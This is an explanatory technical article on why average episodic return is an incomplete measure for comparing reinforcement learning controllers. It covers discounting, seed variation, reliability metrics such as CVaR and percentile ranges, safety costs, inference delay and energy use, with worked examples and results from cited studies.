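# Multi-objective evaluation of reinforcement learning for control: why episodic return is not enough

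## What does episodic return measure?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical signal called the reward. In control, the decisions are commands to a physical or simulated system, such as motor torques for a walking robot or heating levels for a building. Researchers usually compare learned controllers by their episodic return, which is the total reward collected in one run of the task, averaged over many runs. This average alone does not show whether each command arrives in time, how much results differ from one training run to the next, or how much energy the method uses.

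### The control loop

Balancing a pole on a cart is the standard first example. The cart slides along a frictionless track with the pole freely hinged on top, and the controller has to keep the pole up by pushing the cart. The details here come from the *Cart Pole* documentation in Gymnasium, a widely used open-source library of test tasks. At every step the controller receives an observation of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then chooses one of two actions, a push to the left or to the right. The simulator computes how the cart and pole move, and returns a new observation and a reward of +1. This repeats until the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

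One such run from start to end is called an episode. Each episode starts with small random values for all four numbers, so the task varies slightly from one episode to the next.

The policy is the rule that maps what the controller observes to an action. In the usual notation, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, where the state is a full description of the situation. The four cart-pole numbers are a full state, but a robot's sensors often give only part of one. In current work the policy is nearly always a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

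### Return, value and expected return

The return of an episode that lasts $T$ steps is the sum of its rewards:

$$G = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T$$

In the cart-pole task, episodic return is the number of steps the episode lasted, 500 at most. That meaning comes entirely from the reward, though. Gymnasium offers a second version of the task with a reward of −1 on the step where the pole falls or the cart leaves the track and 0 on every other step. Under that rule, a controller that fails after 20 steps and one that fails after 480 both get a return of −1.

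Many algorithms train on a discounted return instead, which shrinks later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no natural end. With a reward of +1 on every step forever and $\gamma = 0.99$, the sum is $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. Discounting can also change which policy scores higher. Suppose one cart-pole policy lasts 500 steps in half its episodes and 20 in the other half, while another always lasts 200. Without discounting, the erratic policy has the higher average return, 260 to 200. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it has the lower one, about 59 to 87, because a reward 300 steps away is multiplied by only about 0.05.

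So the return an algorithm is trained on may differ from the return in the results table. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of controllers that learn partly from trajectories generated by a model, trains with $\gamma = 0.997$ and reports the undiscounted return. This is common practice, and "return" in a results table normally means the undiscounted sum unless stated otherwise.

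The value function extends the idea from whole episodes to single states. It gives the return that a policy collects on average from state $s$ onwards:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots \mid S_0 = s\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over the random outcomes of following the policy. An upright, motionless pole has a high value, and a pole at 11 degrees and falling fast has a value barely above 1. The value of a state equals the average of the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state, so algorithms can learn this function by using every step of experience to correct their estimate.

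Averaging the value over the states in which episodes begin gives one number for the whole policy, its expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[v_\pi(s_0)\right]$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is the average episodic return. Nobody can compute it exactly unless they know the plant's dynamics and the problem is small, so in practice people estimate it. They let the policy play $n$ episodes and take the mean:

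$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G^{(i)}$$

The typical error of this estimate is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If returns have a standard deviation of 100, the standard error is about 32 after ten episodes and 10 after a hundred. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) ran each policy they examined for 500 episodes to get close to its true value. They used the same 500 starting states for every policy so that none got easier ones.

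### From a training run to a reported number

A training run is one complete training of an algorithm from one random seed, an integer that initializes the random number generator. In experiments on a small grid-world task in *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), the seed determined the network's initial weights, the order of the training maps, and the random draws the policy used to choose actions. Rerunning the same seed reproduced the trained weights bit for bit.

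Results often vary with the random seed, so researchers train several times, using a different seed for each run. *Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, 2024), an MIT lecture, describes five runs or fewer as typical and recommends roughly 10 to 20. Researchers do fewer runs mainly because training is expensive. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark of power-grid control tasks, uses 5 seeds per task and 10 to 50 evaluation episodes per seed.

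*Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* follows the usual protocol. It trains each method from ten seeds and periodically runs evaluation episodes, from which the policy does not learn. It averages the returns within each run, then averages the ten run means. Averaging within runs first matters because the runs are the independent results, and a hundred episodes from one trained policy are still evidence about only one training run.

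Plotting that average against the amount of experience gives a learning curve, the most common figure in the field. Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues (2024), in *Open RL Benchmark*, went through the curves in a selection of influential papers and found no uniform practice on any element:

- The vertical axis may show the return collected while the algorithm is learning, with its exploratory random actions included. More often it shows the return from separate evaluation episodes with exploration switched off, which gives a more precise measurement.
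- The horizontal axis normally counts interactions with the environment. These are not always decisions. In the Control Suite experiments just described, the simulator applies every action twice, so 500,000 environment steps are 250,000 decisions.
- The shaded band around the curve is usually one standard deviation, but it can be half of one, the full range from worst to best, or a confidence interval for the mean. Some papers leave it unexplained or leave it out.
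- Many papers smooth the curve, and few describe how.

"Performance" can also mean a different quantity. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) uses it to mean the average return over every episode of a training run, including early failures, so an algorithm that learns quickly scores higher than one that reaches the same level later.

### What varies: the moment, the training run and the rollout

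Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, separated the variation in these numbers by where it arises. Their division is useful because "the results vary" can mean quite different things.

Performance can fall during a training run, because an update based on a limited sample of episodes can make the policy worse. Echevarrieta and colleagues trained one algorithm on seven simulated tasks, with 30 seeds each, and scored how far the current policy had fallen below the best one so far. A score of 0 means that the current policy is the best yet, and 1 means that its return has dropped to the run's average or lower. The median score was 0.02 for a lunar-landing task and 0.44 for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker.

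Researchers therefore have to choose which policy to report. Some libraries return the last policy by default. Others keep the one that did best in recent training episodes, and some can evaluate policies separately at intervals and keep the best one. In the same experiments, separate evaluation found a better policy than either alternative in about 66% of comparisons. Two teams could therefore publish different returns from the same training run.

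Training runs that differ only in their seed can have very different returns. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which describes a system that uses language models to write learning algorithms, gives an example from MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. A run of one of these algorithms either solves the task with a return of about −130 or fails with a return of exactly −200. The average return was −178.6 over three seeds, two of which failed, and −144.9 over ten seeds, eight of which succeeded.

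A rollout is one episode played by a fixed, trained policy. Rollouts differ because the starting state varies, the plant may respond randomly, and some policies choose their actions partly at random. Reveron-Fonseca isolated this variation by freezing the weights from 60 training runs and replaying each policy three more times with new random draws. This evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance between runs in a yes-or-no verdict on whether a run had learned the task.

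Running more rollouts reduces only the noise between rollouts. A thousand episodes with one policy measure that policy's return very well, but they don't measure how much the algorithm's results vary across training seeds. Someone deploying one trained controller mostly needs many rollouts, while someone choosing an algorithm to train a new controller for each new machine needs many training runs.

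### The algorithms and test suites that recur

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) collects a batch of experience with the current policy and makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the value function predicted. It clips the training objective so that moving an action's probability too far in one update brings no further gain (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes it as one of the most popular on-policy methods, which learn from data gathered by the current policy.

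Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly, and it adds a bonus to the reward for keeping actions varied. Twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) also reuses past experience, and it updates the policy less often than the value estimates to keep the policy from exploiting overestimated values. Deep Q-network (DQN) suits tasks with few possible actions. It learns the value of each action and picks the one with the highest value. TD-MPC learns a compact model of the plant and uses it at every step to search for a good short sequence of actions, with a value function estimating the return after that sequence. Its successor, TD-MPC2, is designed to work across many tasks with the same settings. Evolution strategies use no value function. They randomly change the policy's weights, run episodes with each variant, and shift the weights towards the variants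 with higher returns.

Most published results come from three collections of tasks. In the DeepMind Control Suite, the policy must balance a simulated body, swing it up or make it walk. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and every return lies between 0 and 1,000 by design. The Gymnasium MuJoCo tasks, which run on the MuJoCo physics simulator, include walking and running robots such as Hopper, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. Their returns have no common scale, so Tanaka and Mahmood had to normalise them by the lowest and highest returns in their own experiments. The Atari suite consists of more than 50 Atari 2600 video games, which the policy typically plays from the screen image. Researchers often convert Atari scores to a scale based on human players' results.

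### Why one average became the standard

The most direct reason for reporting episodic return is that the algorithms optimise it. The formal problem in reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return, so measuring return tests whether an algorithm does what it was designed to do. The training objective differs somewhat from the reported sum because of discounting and SAC's bonus for varied actions, but the two are close enough that few papers discuss the difference.

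Return is also easy to record. In Gymnasium's *Basic Usage*, a single call sends an action to the simulator and returns the next observation and the reward, so the experimenter only has to add up the rewards. This requires no timing or power measurements, and the result does not depend on which computer ran the test. *Gymnasium* (2024) attributes researchers' difficulty in comparing and building on each other's work partly to a lack of standard environments and implementations. A shared interface that returns a reward at every step made comparison by return easy.

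The last attraction is that episodic return can rank any two policies. Value functions alone give only a partial ranking. One policy is at least as good as another if its value is at least as high in every state, but in many pairs each policy has the higher value in some states. Averaging over starting states gives each policy a single number, which makes all policies comparable. After rescaling, scores can also be averaged across tasks to give one ranking for a whole suite.

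Using episodic return to measure performance relies on the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Even if this is true, a particular reward may not express the whole goal. The usual cart-pole reward, for example, is +1 for each step the pole stays up, regardless of how hard the controller pushes or how long it takes to choose an action.

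## Why is average return not enough to choose a controller?

The cart-pole reward leaves out computing time, and that gap is one part of a more general argument against choosing controllers by average return alone. The argument has three premises:

1. An average discards the shape of the distribution, so policies that behave very differently can share one mean.
2. Some costs never enter the reward, because the simulator waits for the policy and nobody meters the computer.
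3. A reward that adds up several goals with fixed weights hides how well the policy met each goal.

Any one of these can make the controller with the highest average return the wrong choice. Each also has exceptions.

### Four invented controllers

Suppose an engineer is choosing a controller for a machine that needs a new command every 20 ms. She runs four candidates for 100 episodes each, with returns between 0 and 1000. The figures below are invented.

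| Controller | Returns over 100 episodes | Mean return | 99th-percentile inference time | Energy to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 every time | 900 | 6 ms | 10 kWh |
| B | 1000 in 90 episodes, 0 in 10 | 900 | 5 ms | 8 kWh |
| C | 950 every time, in a simulator that waits | 950 | 35 ms | 60 kWh |
| D | 880 every time | 880 | 1 ms | 2 kWh |

Inference time is the time a policy needs to compute one action, and 99% of actions take no longer than the 99th-percentile time.

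C has the highest mean return, A and B tie for second, and D has the lowest. But B fails completely in one episode out of ten. At least 1% of C's actions take 35 ms or more, so at 50 actions per second, a command arrives late about every two seconds. D scores 70 points less than C but needs a thirtieth of the energy to train. The right choice depends on how much failures, late commands and electricity use matter to the machine's owner.

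### Averages discard the shape of the distribution

A and B have the same mean return because B's is 0.9 × 1000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) point out in *Beyond Expected Return* that infinitely many other distributions have the same mean. Reporting the median would be worse here, since it is 1000 for B and 900 for A. Chan and colleagues found that their reliability metrics show weaknesses that both the mean and the median obscure. The conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst results, does separate the two controllers. Over the worst 10% of episodes, it is 900 for A and 0 for B.

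The tie is also uncertain. Ten failures in 100 episodes are consistent with a true failure rate of about 5.5% to 17%, so B's expected return could be between about 825 and 945. Even if the true rate is exactly 10%, B would score below D in about one in five repeat tests of 100 episodes.

A serious defence of averaging is that if the return measures how much the owner values each outcome, then a gamble is worth its average value, and A and B are equally good. On this view, anyone who prefers A must think a failure is worse than a return of 0 implies, so the problem is the reward scale rather than the averaging.

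People can check whether a reward scale prices failures sensibly. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did so by looking for the point at which a reward function is indifferent between a safe option and a gamble. For A and B, that point is the success probability $p$ at which

$$900 = p \times 1000 + (1-p) \times 0$$

which gives $p = 0.9$. The scale in the table therefore treats one complete failure in ten episodes as a fair price for 100 extra points in each of the other nine.

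*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* compares three trips, in which a car stays parked, reaches its destination, or crashes halfway there. It estimates their returns under nine published reward functions for which this was possible, and seven gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. It also calculates how many kilometres per collision each function required before driving became better than staying parked. Even the strictest function accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as the paper's rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. The sample is small and covers only driving, but it shows that published reward scales can be very far from what people would accept.

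Mean return is enough to compare policies when chance affects all their returns in the same way. Flageat and colleagues give the example of a sensor that adds the same random noise to every reward.

### Some costs never enter the reward

If the reward leaves something out, the return cannot reflect it. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of simulated robot tasks that report a safety cost separately from the reward. In one task, a ball-shaped robot pushes a block to a goal, and entering a hazard zone adds to the cost. A policy counts as safe if its cost stays below 25 per episode. PPO, which ignored the cost, reached an average return of 64.5 with a cost of 227.7. FOCOPS, an algorithm that maximises reward under a limit on cost, reached 64.3 with a cost of 24.4. Each figure is an average over ten training runs. The typical uncertainty on this task is about 30%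 either way, so the close match in return may be partly luck, but the ninefold difference in cost is much too large to be explained that way.

Policies that behave differently can have similar returns. In a task where the robot has to visit as many goals as possible, a PPO policy went straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals in one episode. A policy from CRPO, an algorithm that switches to reducing cost whenever cost is over the limit, went around most of the hazards and reached 31.

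Researchers rarely measure computing time and computing energy alongside return, and the standard training loop makes both easy to overlook. The simulator advances only once it has received an action, so simulated time stands still while the policy computes. Two policies that always choose the same actions therefore get the same return, even if one needs a hundred times as long to choose them. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, call it unrealistic to assume that the environment waits for the policy.

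Whether the environment waits for the policy to choose an action is a design choice. *Realtime-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models on interactive tasks, can run with a paused clock, which sets the delay before each action to zero, or with a wall clock, which advances the task by the actual inference time. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) describes a loop with a fixed update interval. If the policy has not finished when the interval ends, the environment applies a null action and moves on.

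*RT-Safe* (2026) tests the safety of agents that move among simulated pedestrians and vehicles, in either a paused mode or a real-time mode. In the real-time mode, one agent received the feedback "While you were deciding, you collided with a pedestrian." That collision could not have happened in the paused mode. But the two modes also give the agent different instructions, so the difference in scores does not measure the effect of timing alone.

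These agents can take seconds to decide, far longer than the 20 ms in the example. The evidence closest to ordinary control comes from *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), which trained two algorithms on four Control Suite tasks and simulated slow inference by either applying each action several steps late or repeating it for several steps. Returns generally fell as the delay or the number of repeats grew. A four-legged robot tolerated repeated actions better than the much simpler cart-pole, probably because the robot is more stable.

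So the harm from slow inference depends on the plant, and Riemer and colleagues explain part of the reason. They measure loss as regret, which is the reward a controller misses compared with the best policy acting at every step, and they split it into three parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{realtime}} = \Delta_{\text{learn}} + \Delta_{\text{inaction}} + \Delta_{\text{delay}}$$

The learning term covers mistakes made while learning and exploring, and it is present even in a simulator that waits for the policy. The inaction term covers the time between the policy's actions, when some default behaviour runs the plant. The delay term arises because the plant's state changes before each action arrives. It is zero if the plant is deterministic, since the current state and the intervening actions determine where the plant will be when the action arrives. Inaction can still reduce performance in a deterministic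 plant. Testing in a simulator that waits therefore misses little about A, B and D, whose actions nearly always arrive in time. C's return of 950 is a poor guide to how it would perform on the real machine.

Running the simulator in real time would make the return reflect lateness, but not the energy used for computing. Tomilin and colleagues found that SAC and PPO performed comparably across four tasks. On one task, in which a robot arm reaches for a target, a full training run took 41 minutes with SAC and 13 with PPO on the same graphics processor. Learning curves plotted against simulator steps do not show this difference in training time. In 2020, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues left SAC and PPO out of their experiments partly because of the environmental impact of thousands more runs.

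The plant's energy use is easier to include in the reward, because the simulator already has the motor commands. Several reward functions in *CRAX* subtract a penalty that grows with the square of the action.

### Weighted sums hide how each goal was met

Most control rewards combine several terms. With $K$ components and fixed weights $\alpha_j$, the reward at each step is

$$r(s,a) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j \, r_j(s,a)$$

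When the reward is a weighted sum of components, the return is the same weighted sum of the components' totals over the episode, so many different combinations of totals give the same return.

One way to handle a safety cost is to subtract it from the reward with a weight of 1. For the *CRAX* results on the easiest version of the arm-reaching task, this gives PPO a score of 205.9 − 84.8 = 121.1 and FOCOPS a score of 149.4 − 24.6 = 124.8. The scores differ by about 3%, but PPO's cost is more than three times the limit and FOCOPS's is just under it.

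A fixed weight can also produce very different trade-offs on different tasks. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO with the same weight of 1 on eight tasks at three difficulty levels. The resulting policies were safe on 88% of tasks at the easiest level, 38% at the middle level and 25% at the hardest.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues varied the weight itself in their 2020 experiments. They mixed the task reward $r_b$ with the number of satisfied constraints $r_c$:

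$$r_m = (1-\alpha)\, r_b + \alpha\, r_c$$

As the constraint weight $\alpha$ rose, the policies soon began to respect the constraints, but when it was too high they performed the task badly. Returns from different values of $\alpha$ are not comparable, because each value defines a different scale. The trade-off became visible only because the researchers plotted the task and constraint components separately.

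Average return is enough to choose a controller if every weight reflects the true value of its component to the owner, for example in money. Two policies with the same return are then equally good, even if one is faster and the other more comfortable. But when Knox and colleagues asked researchers how they had designed their driving rewards, all eight teams that described the process had chosen a weighted sum and then adjusted it by trial and error until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. Weights chosen this way are partly training settings, and they may not reflect what anyone would pay to avoid a collision.

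Rewards also include hints, which are terms that guide learning but that nobody values for their own sake. Knox and colleagues found hints in 13 of the 19 driving publications they reviewed, including bonuses for staying near the centre of the lane. A policy can then earn a high return by following the hints well. Of the eight papers with hints that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only three reported return, and most compared policies by other measures. Leaving a term out is also a choice, because the reward then does not depend on that outcome. Even if the reward included everything that matters, the total would not show how well the policy did on each part.

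### Nine challenges and a piece of advice

Researchers at Google and DeepMind made much of this argument several years ago. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, listed nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside simulators. The 2020 study turned most of them into test tasks, and the journal version, *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2021), gives the list in this order:

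1. learning on a live system from limited data
2. delays in sensors, actuators or rewards
3. large numbers of state and action variables
4. constraints that the system should rarely or never violate
5. plants that the controller can observe only partly, or that change over time
6. rewards with several objectives, or poorly specified ones
7. producing actions quickly enough
8. learning from the logs of another controller
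9. policies that human operators can understand

The 2019 paper argues that no single number for cumulative reward can summarise the quality of a policy. Its advice is to report a vector with one total for each component of the reward:

$$J^{\text{multi}}(\pi) = \left(\sum_{i} r_1(s_i,a_i),\; \dots,\; \sum_{i} r_K(s_i,a_i)\right)$$

The people affected by the system can then see the compromises in each policy and choose the policy they prefer. The paper also recommends counting violations of each safety constraint separately.

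This advice helps only with quantities that are already in the reward. The 2019 paper's summary of metrics omits inference time. Instead, the paper proposes running the simulator in real time, so that slow inference would affect the results. None of the nine challenges concerns the computers' electricity use.

Similar advice appears in current work. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a common mistake to treat the reward as the only evaluation metric and recommends also reporting energy, collisions, constraint violations and inference time. *Privacy-Preserving Prompted Policy Search for Robotic Control* (2026) uses a language model to search for robot controllers and reports each candidate's reward components along with the return, because the total may not indicate which behaviour produced it. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical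 Systems* (2026) compares learned controllers with three established types of controller on tracking accuracy, computational efficiency and robustness to disturbances and cyberattacks.

### When return alone is adequate

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that average return makes sense when return is the only thing anyone wants to optimise. This is true of much research on learning algorithms. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agent learns to play an Atari game better with a new rule for updating the value function than with the old one. The game score is the only goal, and no physical machine needs commands in real time. If both versions use the same network and nearly the same amount of computation, their inference times and energy use are about equal. Average return over enough training runs is then the right measure, and extra metrics would add little.

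Whether return is enough to compare algorithms can also depend on a task's difficulty. On the easiest versions of two tasks in *CRAX*, one with a humanoid under a low ceiling and one with a two-legged walker on a path with hazard zones, even PPO ended within the cost limit, so the algorithms differed only in reward. On the hardest versions, PPO exceeded the limit in both tasks. Evaluators would have to measure the cost to know which versions they could safely compare by return alone.

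## How is reliability measured, and does it change the ranking of algorithms?

Controller B from the invented example fails in one episode out of ten, yet its mean return equals that of controller A, which never fails. Reliability measures capture this difference by assessing how much performance varies and how bad its worst cases are. Either can be a problem within one training run, across training runs, or across rollouts of one trained policy.

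### Spread and worst cases

The interquartile range (IQR) is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of a set of results, which is the width of the middle half. For the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst results, Chan and colleagues give the formula

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \le \text{VaR}_\alpha(X)\right]$$

where $X$ is one result, such as the return of an episode, and $\text{VaR}_\alpha(X)$ is the value that a fraction $\alpha$ of the results fall at or below. The measure comes from finance, where it describes the losses of an investment in its worst periods.

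Suppose a policy is run for 20 episodes. Two return 100, six return 800, six return 900 and six return 1000, so the mean is 820. The 25th percentile is 800 and the 75th is 1000, so the IQR is 200. The worst 10% are the two episodes that returned 100, so $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}$ is 100. If an engineer repairs the fault behind those two episodes and they return 700 instead, CVaR rises to 700 but the IQR is still 200.

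Chan and colleagues chose the IQR because a few outliers can distort a standard deviation, and because training results often form two clusters, one near the starting level and one near the final level. But the IQR leaves out the extremes, so rare failures do not affect it. Controllers A and B both have an IQR of 0, since the middle half of B's episodes all return 1000.

The formula above can give the wrong CVaR when many results are equal. For controller B at $\alpha = 0.2$, the 20th percentile is 1000, so the formula averages all 100 episodes and gives 900, but the worst 20 episodes average 500. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, avoid this by sorting the results and averaging the worst fraction $\alpha$ of them.

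### Seven metrics from two statistics

Chan and colleagues applied these statistics to each place where variation arises, which gave seven metrics.

| Where results vary | Spread | Worst cases |
|---|---|---|
| Over time within a training run | IQR of the changes in performance, within a sliding window | CVaR of the changes between evaluations; CVaR of the drawdown |
| Between training runs | IQR across runs, after smoothing each curve | CVaR of the runs' final performance |
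| Between rollouts of a fixed policy | IQR across rollouts | CVaR across rollouts |

Measuring variation over time takes some care, because performance is supposed to change during training. Imagine two runs, each evaluated six times. The first scores 0, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500. The second scores 0, 200, 100, 400, 300 and 500. Both contain the same six numbers, so the IQR of the raw scores is the same for both. Chan and colleagues therefore remove the trend first by subtracting the previous score from each score:

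$$y'_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$$

The steady run becomes 100, 100, 100, 100 and 100, with an IQR of 0. The erratic run becomes 200, −100, 300, −100 and 200, with an IQR of 300.

Chan and colleagues prefer differencing to fitting and subtracting a trend line because they think training curves behave roughly like random walks, in which the effect of every shock persists. Their evidence for this is mixed, since a standard statistical test rejected the random-walk model for 72% of the raw curves they examined. Differencing does have one practical advantage, which is that it has no settings to choose.

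The two worst-case metrics within a run separate sudden drops from slow ones. Drawdown is the gap between the current performance and the highest so far:

$$\text{Drawdown}_T = R_T - \max_{t \le T} R_t$$

A policy that scores 800, 750, 700, 650 and 600 in successive evaluations never loses more than 50 at once, but it ends 200 below its peak, a drawdown of −200. Of the seven metrics, only drawdown depends on how often the experimenter evaluates the policy, because frequent evaluation catches more of the peaks. The drawdowns of two algorithms are therefore comparable only if the experimenter evaluated both at the same intervals.

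To measure variation between runs, Chan and colleagues first smooth each training curve so that short-term fluctuations are not counted twice. They use the CVaR of final performance across runs to estimate how well an unlucky training run turns out.

### The best median and the best reliability

To test the metrics, Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 runs per task, and collected 30 rollouts from each run's final policy. They ranked the algorithms on each task and averaged the ranks. They then compared each pair of algorithms by shuffling runs between them 10,000 times and counting how often chance alone produced a gap in rank as large as the real one.

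SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training and were about equal, but SAC was more reliable on every metric measured during training. After training, both ranked relatively poorly for spread and worst-case performance across rollouts. On 60 Atari games, Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, had significantly better median performance than IQN, a DQN variant that learns the whole distribution of returns. But IQN did better than Rainbow on many of the reliability metrics, though some of those differences were not statistically significant.

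The best algorithm by median performance is not always the most reliable. This may not matter much to someone choosing a controller, because Chan and colleagues divide each metric by a measure of the algorithm's own performance, which for rollouts is its median return. Suppose one policy has a median return of 6000 and a CVaR of 3000, while another has a median of 1000 and a CVaR of 900. The scores are then 0.5 and 0.9, so the second policy counts as more reliable. Most people would still want the first, because its worst episodes return more than three times as much. A poor rank for SAC across rollouts therefore means that its bad episodes are bad compared with its usual ones, though they may still be better than another algorithm's good ones.

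The conclusion is also limited because Chan and colleagues tuned each algorithm's settings on the robot tasks for final performance, and different settings might have given steadier training. The Atari data are limited too, with only five training runs per game, so the worst few per cent of runs was in practice the single worst run. SAC usually had the same or less spread between runs than the other algorithms, but it had slightly more on HalfCheetah.

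### Variation between training runs

Papers that compare algorithms usually show a range around the average, most often a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true average in 95% of repeated experiments. It shows how precisely the average is estimated, and like the standard error it shrinks as researchers add runs. The spread between runs does not shrink, so the next run is as hard to predict after a hundred runs as after ten.

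Tomilin and colleagues used confidence intervals appropriately to decide how many seeds *CRAX* needed. The intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, so the researchers chose ten. Using ten seeds makes the averages trustworthy, but a narrow interval doesn't show that individual runs agree.

Even the standard deviation can mislead when training runs either succeed or fail. Suppose 70 of 100 runs reach a return of 800 and 30 stay at 0. Returns commonly split into two groups like this.

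- The mean is 560, a return that no run achieved.
- The 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 488 to 632, and it contains none of the runs.
- The mean plus or minus one standard deviation covers about 193 to 927, which leaves out all 30 failures.
- The 5th percentile is 0 and the 95th is 800, so the range between them includes both groups.

Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO 100 times on pendulum-swingup, where a weak motor has to swing a pole upright and keep it there. About 30% of the runs failed, with performance near 0. These runs fell outside the band of one standard deviation around the mean, so the usual plot would hide them. Across 59 tasks, normality tests gave evidence against a normal distribution in about two thirds of the PPO and SAC results, so the problem is widespread.

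Their replacement is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, divided by the range of possible scores on the task:

$$\text{min-max IPR-90} = \frac{U^{(95)} - U^{(5)}}{M - m}$$

Here $U^{(95)}$ and $U^{(5)}$ are the 95th and 5th percentiles of performance across training runs, and $M$ and $m$ are the highest and lowest possible scores, which are 1000 and 0 for the DeepMind Control Suite. In the invented example above, the value is 80%. Tanaka and Mahmood suggest 5% as a rough standard for an acceptable value. This was the largest value they measured when they repeatedly trained image-recognition and similar networks on fixed data.

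They then compared four algorithms on 48 Control Suite tasks, running each algorithm 100 times on each task. All results below are percentages of the 0 to 1000 scale, averaged over tasks. Performance is the average return over the whole training run.

| | PPO | SAC | TD-MPC | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per training run | 10 million | 1 million | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Mean | 28.1 | 26.8 | 39.2 | 40.0 |
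| Median | 28.9 | 26.4 | 39.8 | 40.7 |
| 5th percentile | 20.6 | 22.2 | 33.7 | 32.6 |
| 5th-to-95th percentile range | 29.3 | 19.9 | 12.0 | 18.2 |

TD-MPC2 has the higher mean and median, but TD-MPC varies a third less and has the better 5th percentile. PPO also does better than SAC on average but worse in bad runs. None of the values is close to 5%.

The swap in ranking between PPO and SAC disappears over the last 100,000 steps of training, when SAC also has the higher median (32.1 to 30.5). The ranking of TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 still depends on the measure in that period, because TD-MPC2 has the higher median (50.2 to 48.6) and TD-MPC has the higher 5th percentile (41.6 to 38.7). These gaps are all a few points at most. Both TD-MPC versions beat PPO and SAC on every measure in the table.

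The comparison is harder to interpret because PPO trained for twenty times as many steps as TD-MPC, and the performance measure includes early training, which takes up a different share of a long run than of a short one. The table compares each algorithm at its usual training length, so it does not show how much PPO would vary after 500,000 steps.

The row for the percentile range also covers only 21 of the 48 tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood left out the 27 tasks on which at least one algorithm scored below 200 even in its 95th-percentile run. They had a good reason, because an algorithm that always fails has little spread and would look reliable. If every run scores between 0 and 20, for example, the range is at most 2%. When they instead dropped only the tasks that each algorithm itself had failed, the order stayed the same, with 28% for PPO, 19% for SAC, 13% for TD-MPC and 18% for TD-MPC2. But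 TD-MPC, the steadiest of the four, was below the threshold on 17 of the 48.

Measuring reliability does not always change the ranking of algorithms. On five Atari games, Rainbow's 5th-percentile performance was 49% of the scale, while DQN's 95th-percentile performance was 28%, so Rainbow's poor runs were better on average than DQN's good ones. The two also had similar spread, 14% and 17%, so anyone choosing between them on these games could ignore the variation.

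The percentile range needs many runs. With five, the 5th and 95th percentiles are nearly the worst and best runs, and one unusual seed can change the range greatly. Tanaka and Mahmood still prefer it to the standard deviation in that case because it reflects results that occurred. They also recommend plotting the individual learning curves and highlighting the 5th-, 50th- and 95th-percentile runs, since an average curve can follow a path that no run took.

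### Which policy to keep when performance falls

A training run produces a long sequence of policies, and the researcher's choice among them affects how reliable an algorithm seems. Chan and colleagues evaluated the last one. If performance has just dropped, the last policy is a poor sample of what the run achieved. Echevarrieta and colleagues compute their score for such drops, which they call degradation, as follows:

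$$D_t = \frac{J^{\text{best}}_t - J_t}{J^{\text{best}}_t - \min(J_t,\, J^{\text{mean}}_t)}$$

Here $J_t$ is the expected return of the current policy, $J^{\text{best}}_t$ that of the best policy so far, and $J^{\text{mean}}_t$ the average over all policies up to that point. The numerator is the drawdown with its sign reversed. The division makes degradation comparable across tasks with different reward scales. If the best policy so far returns 800, the average return is 400 and the current policy returns 600, the drawdown is −200 and the degradation is 0.5.

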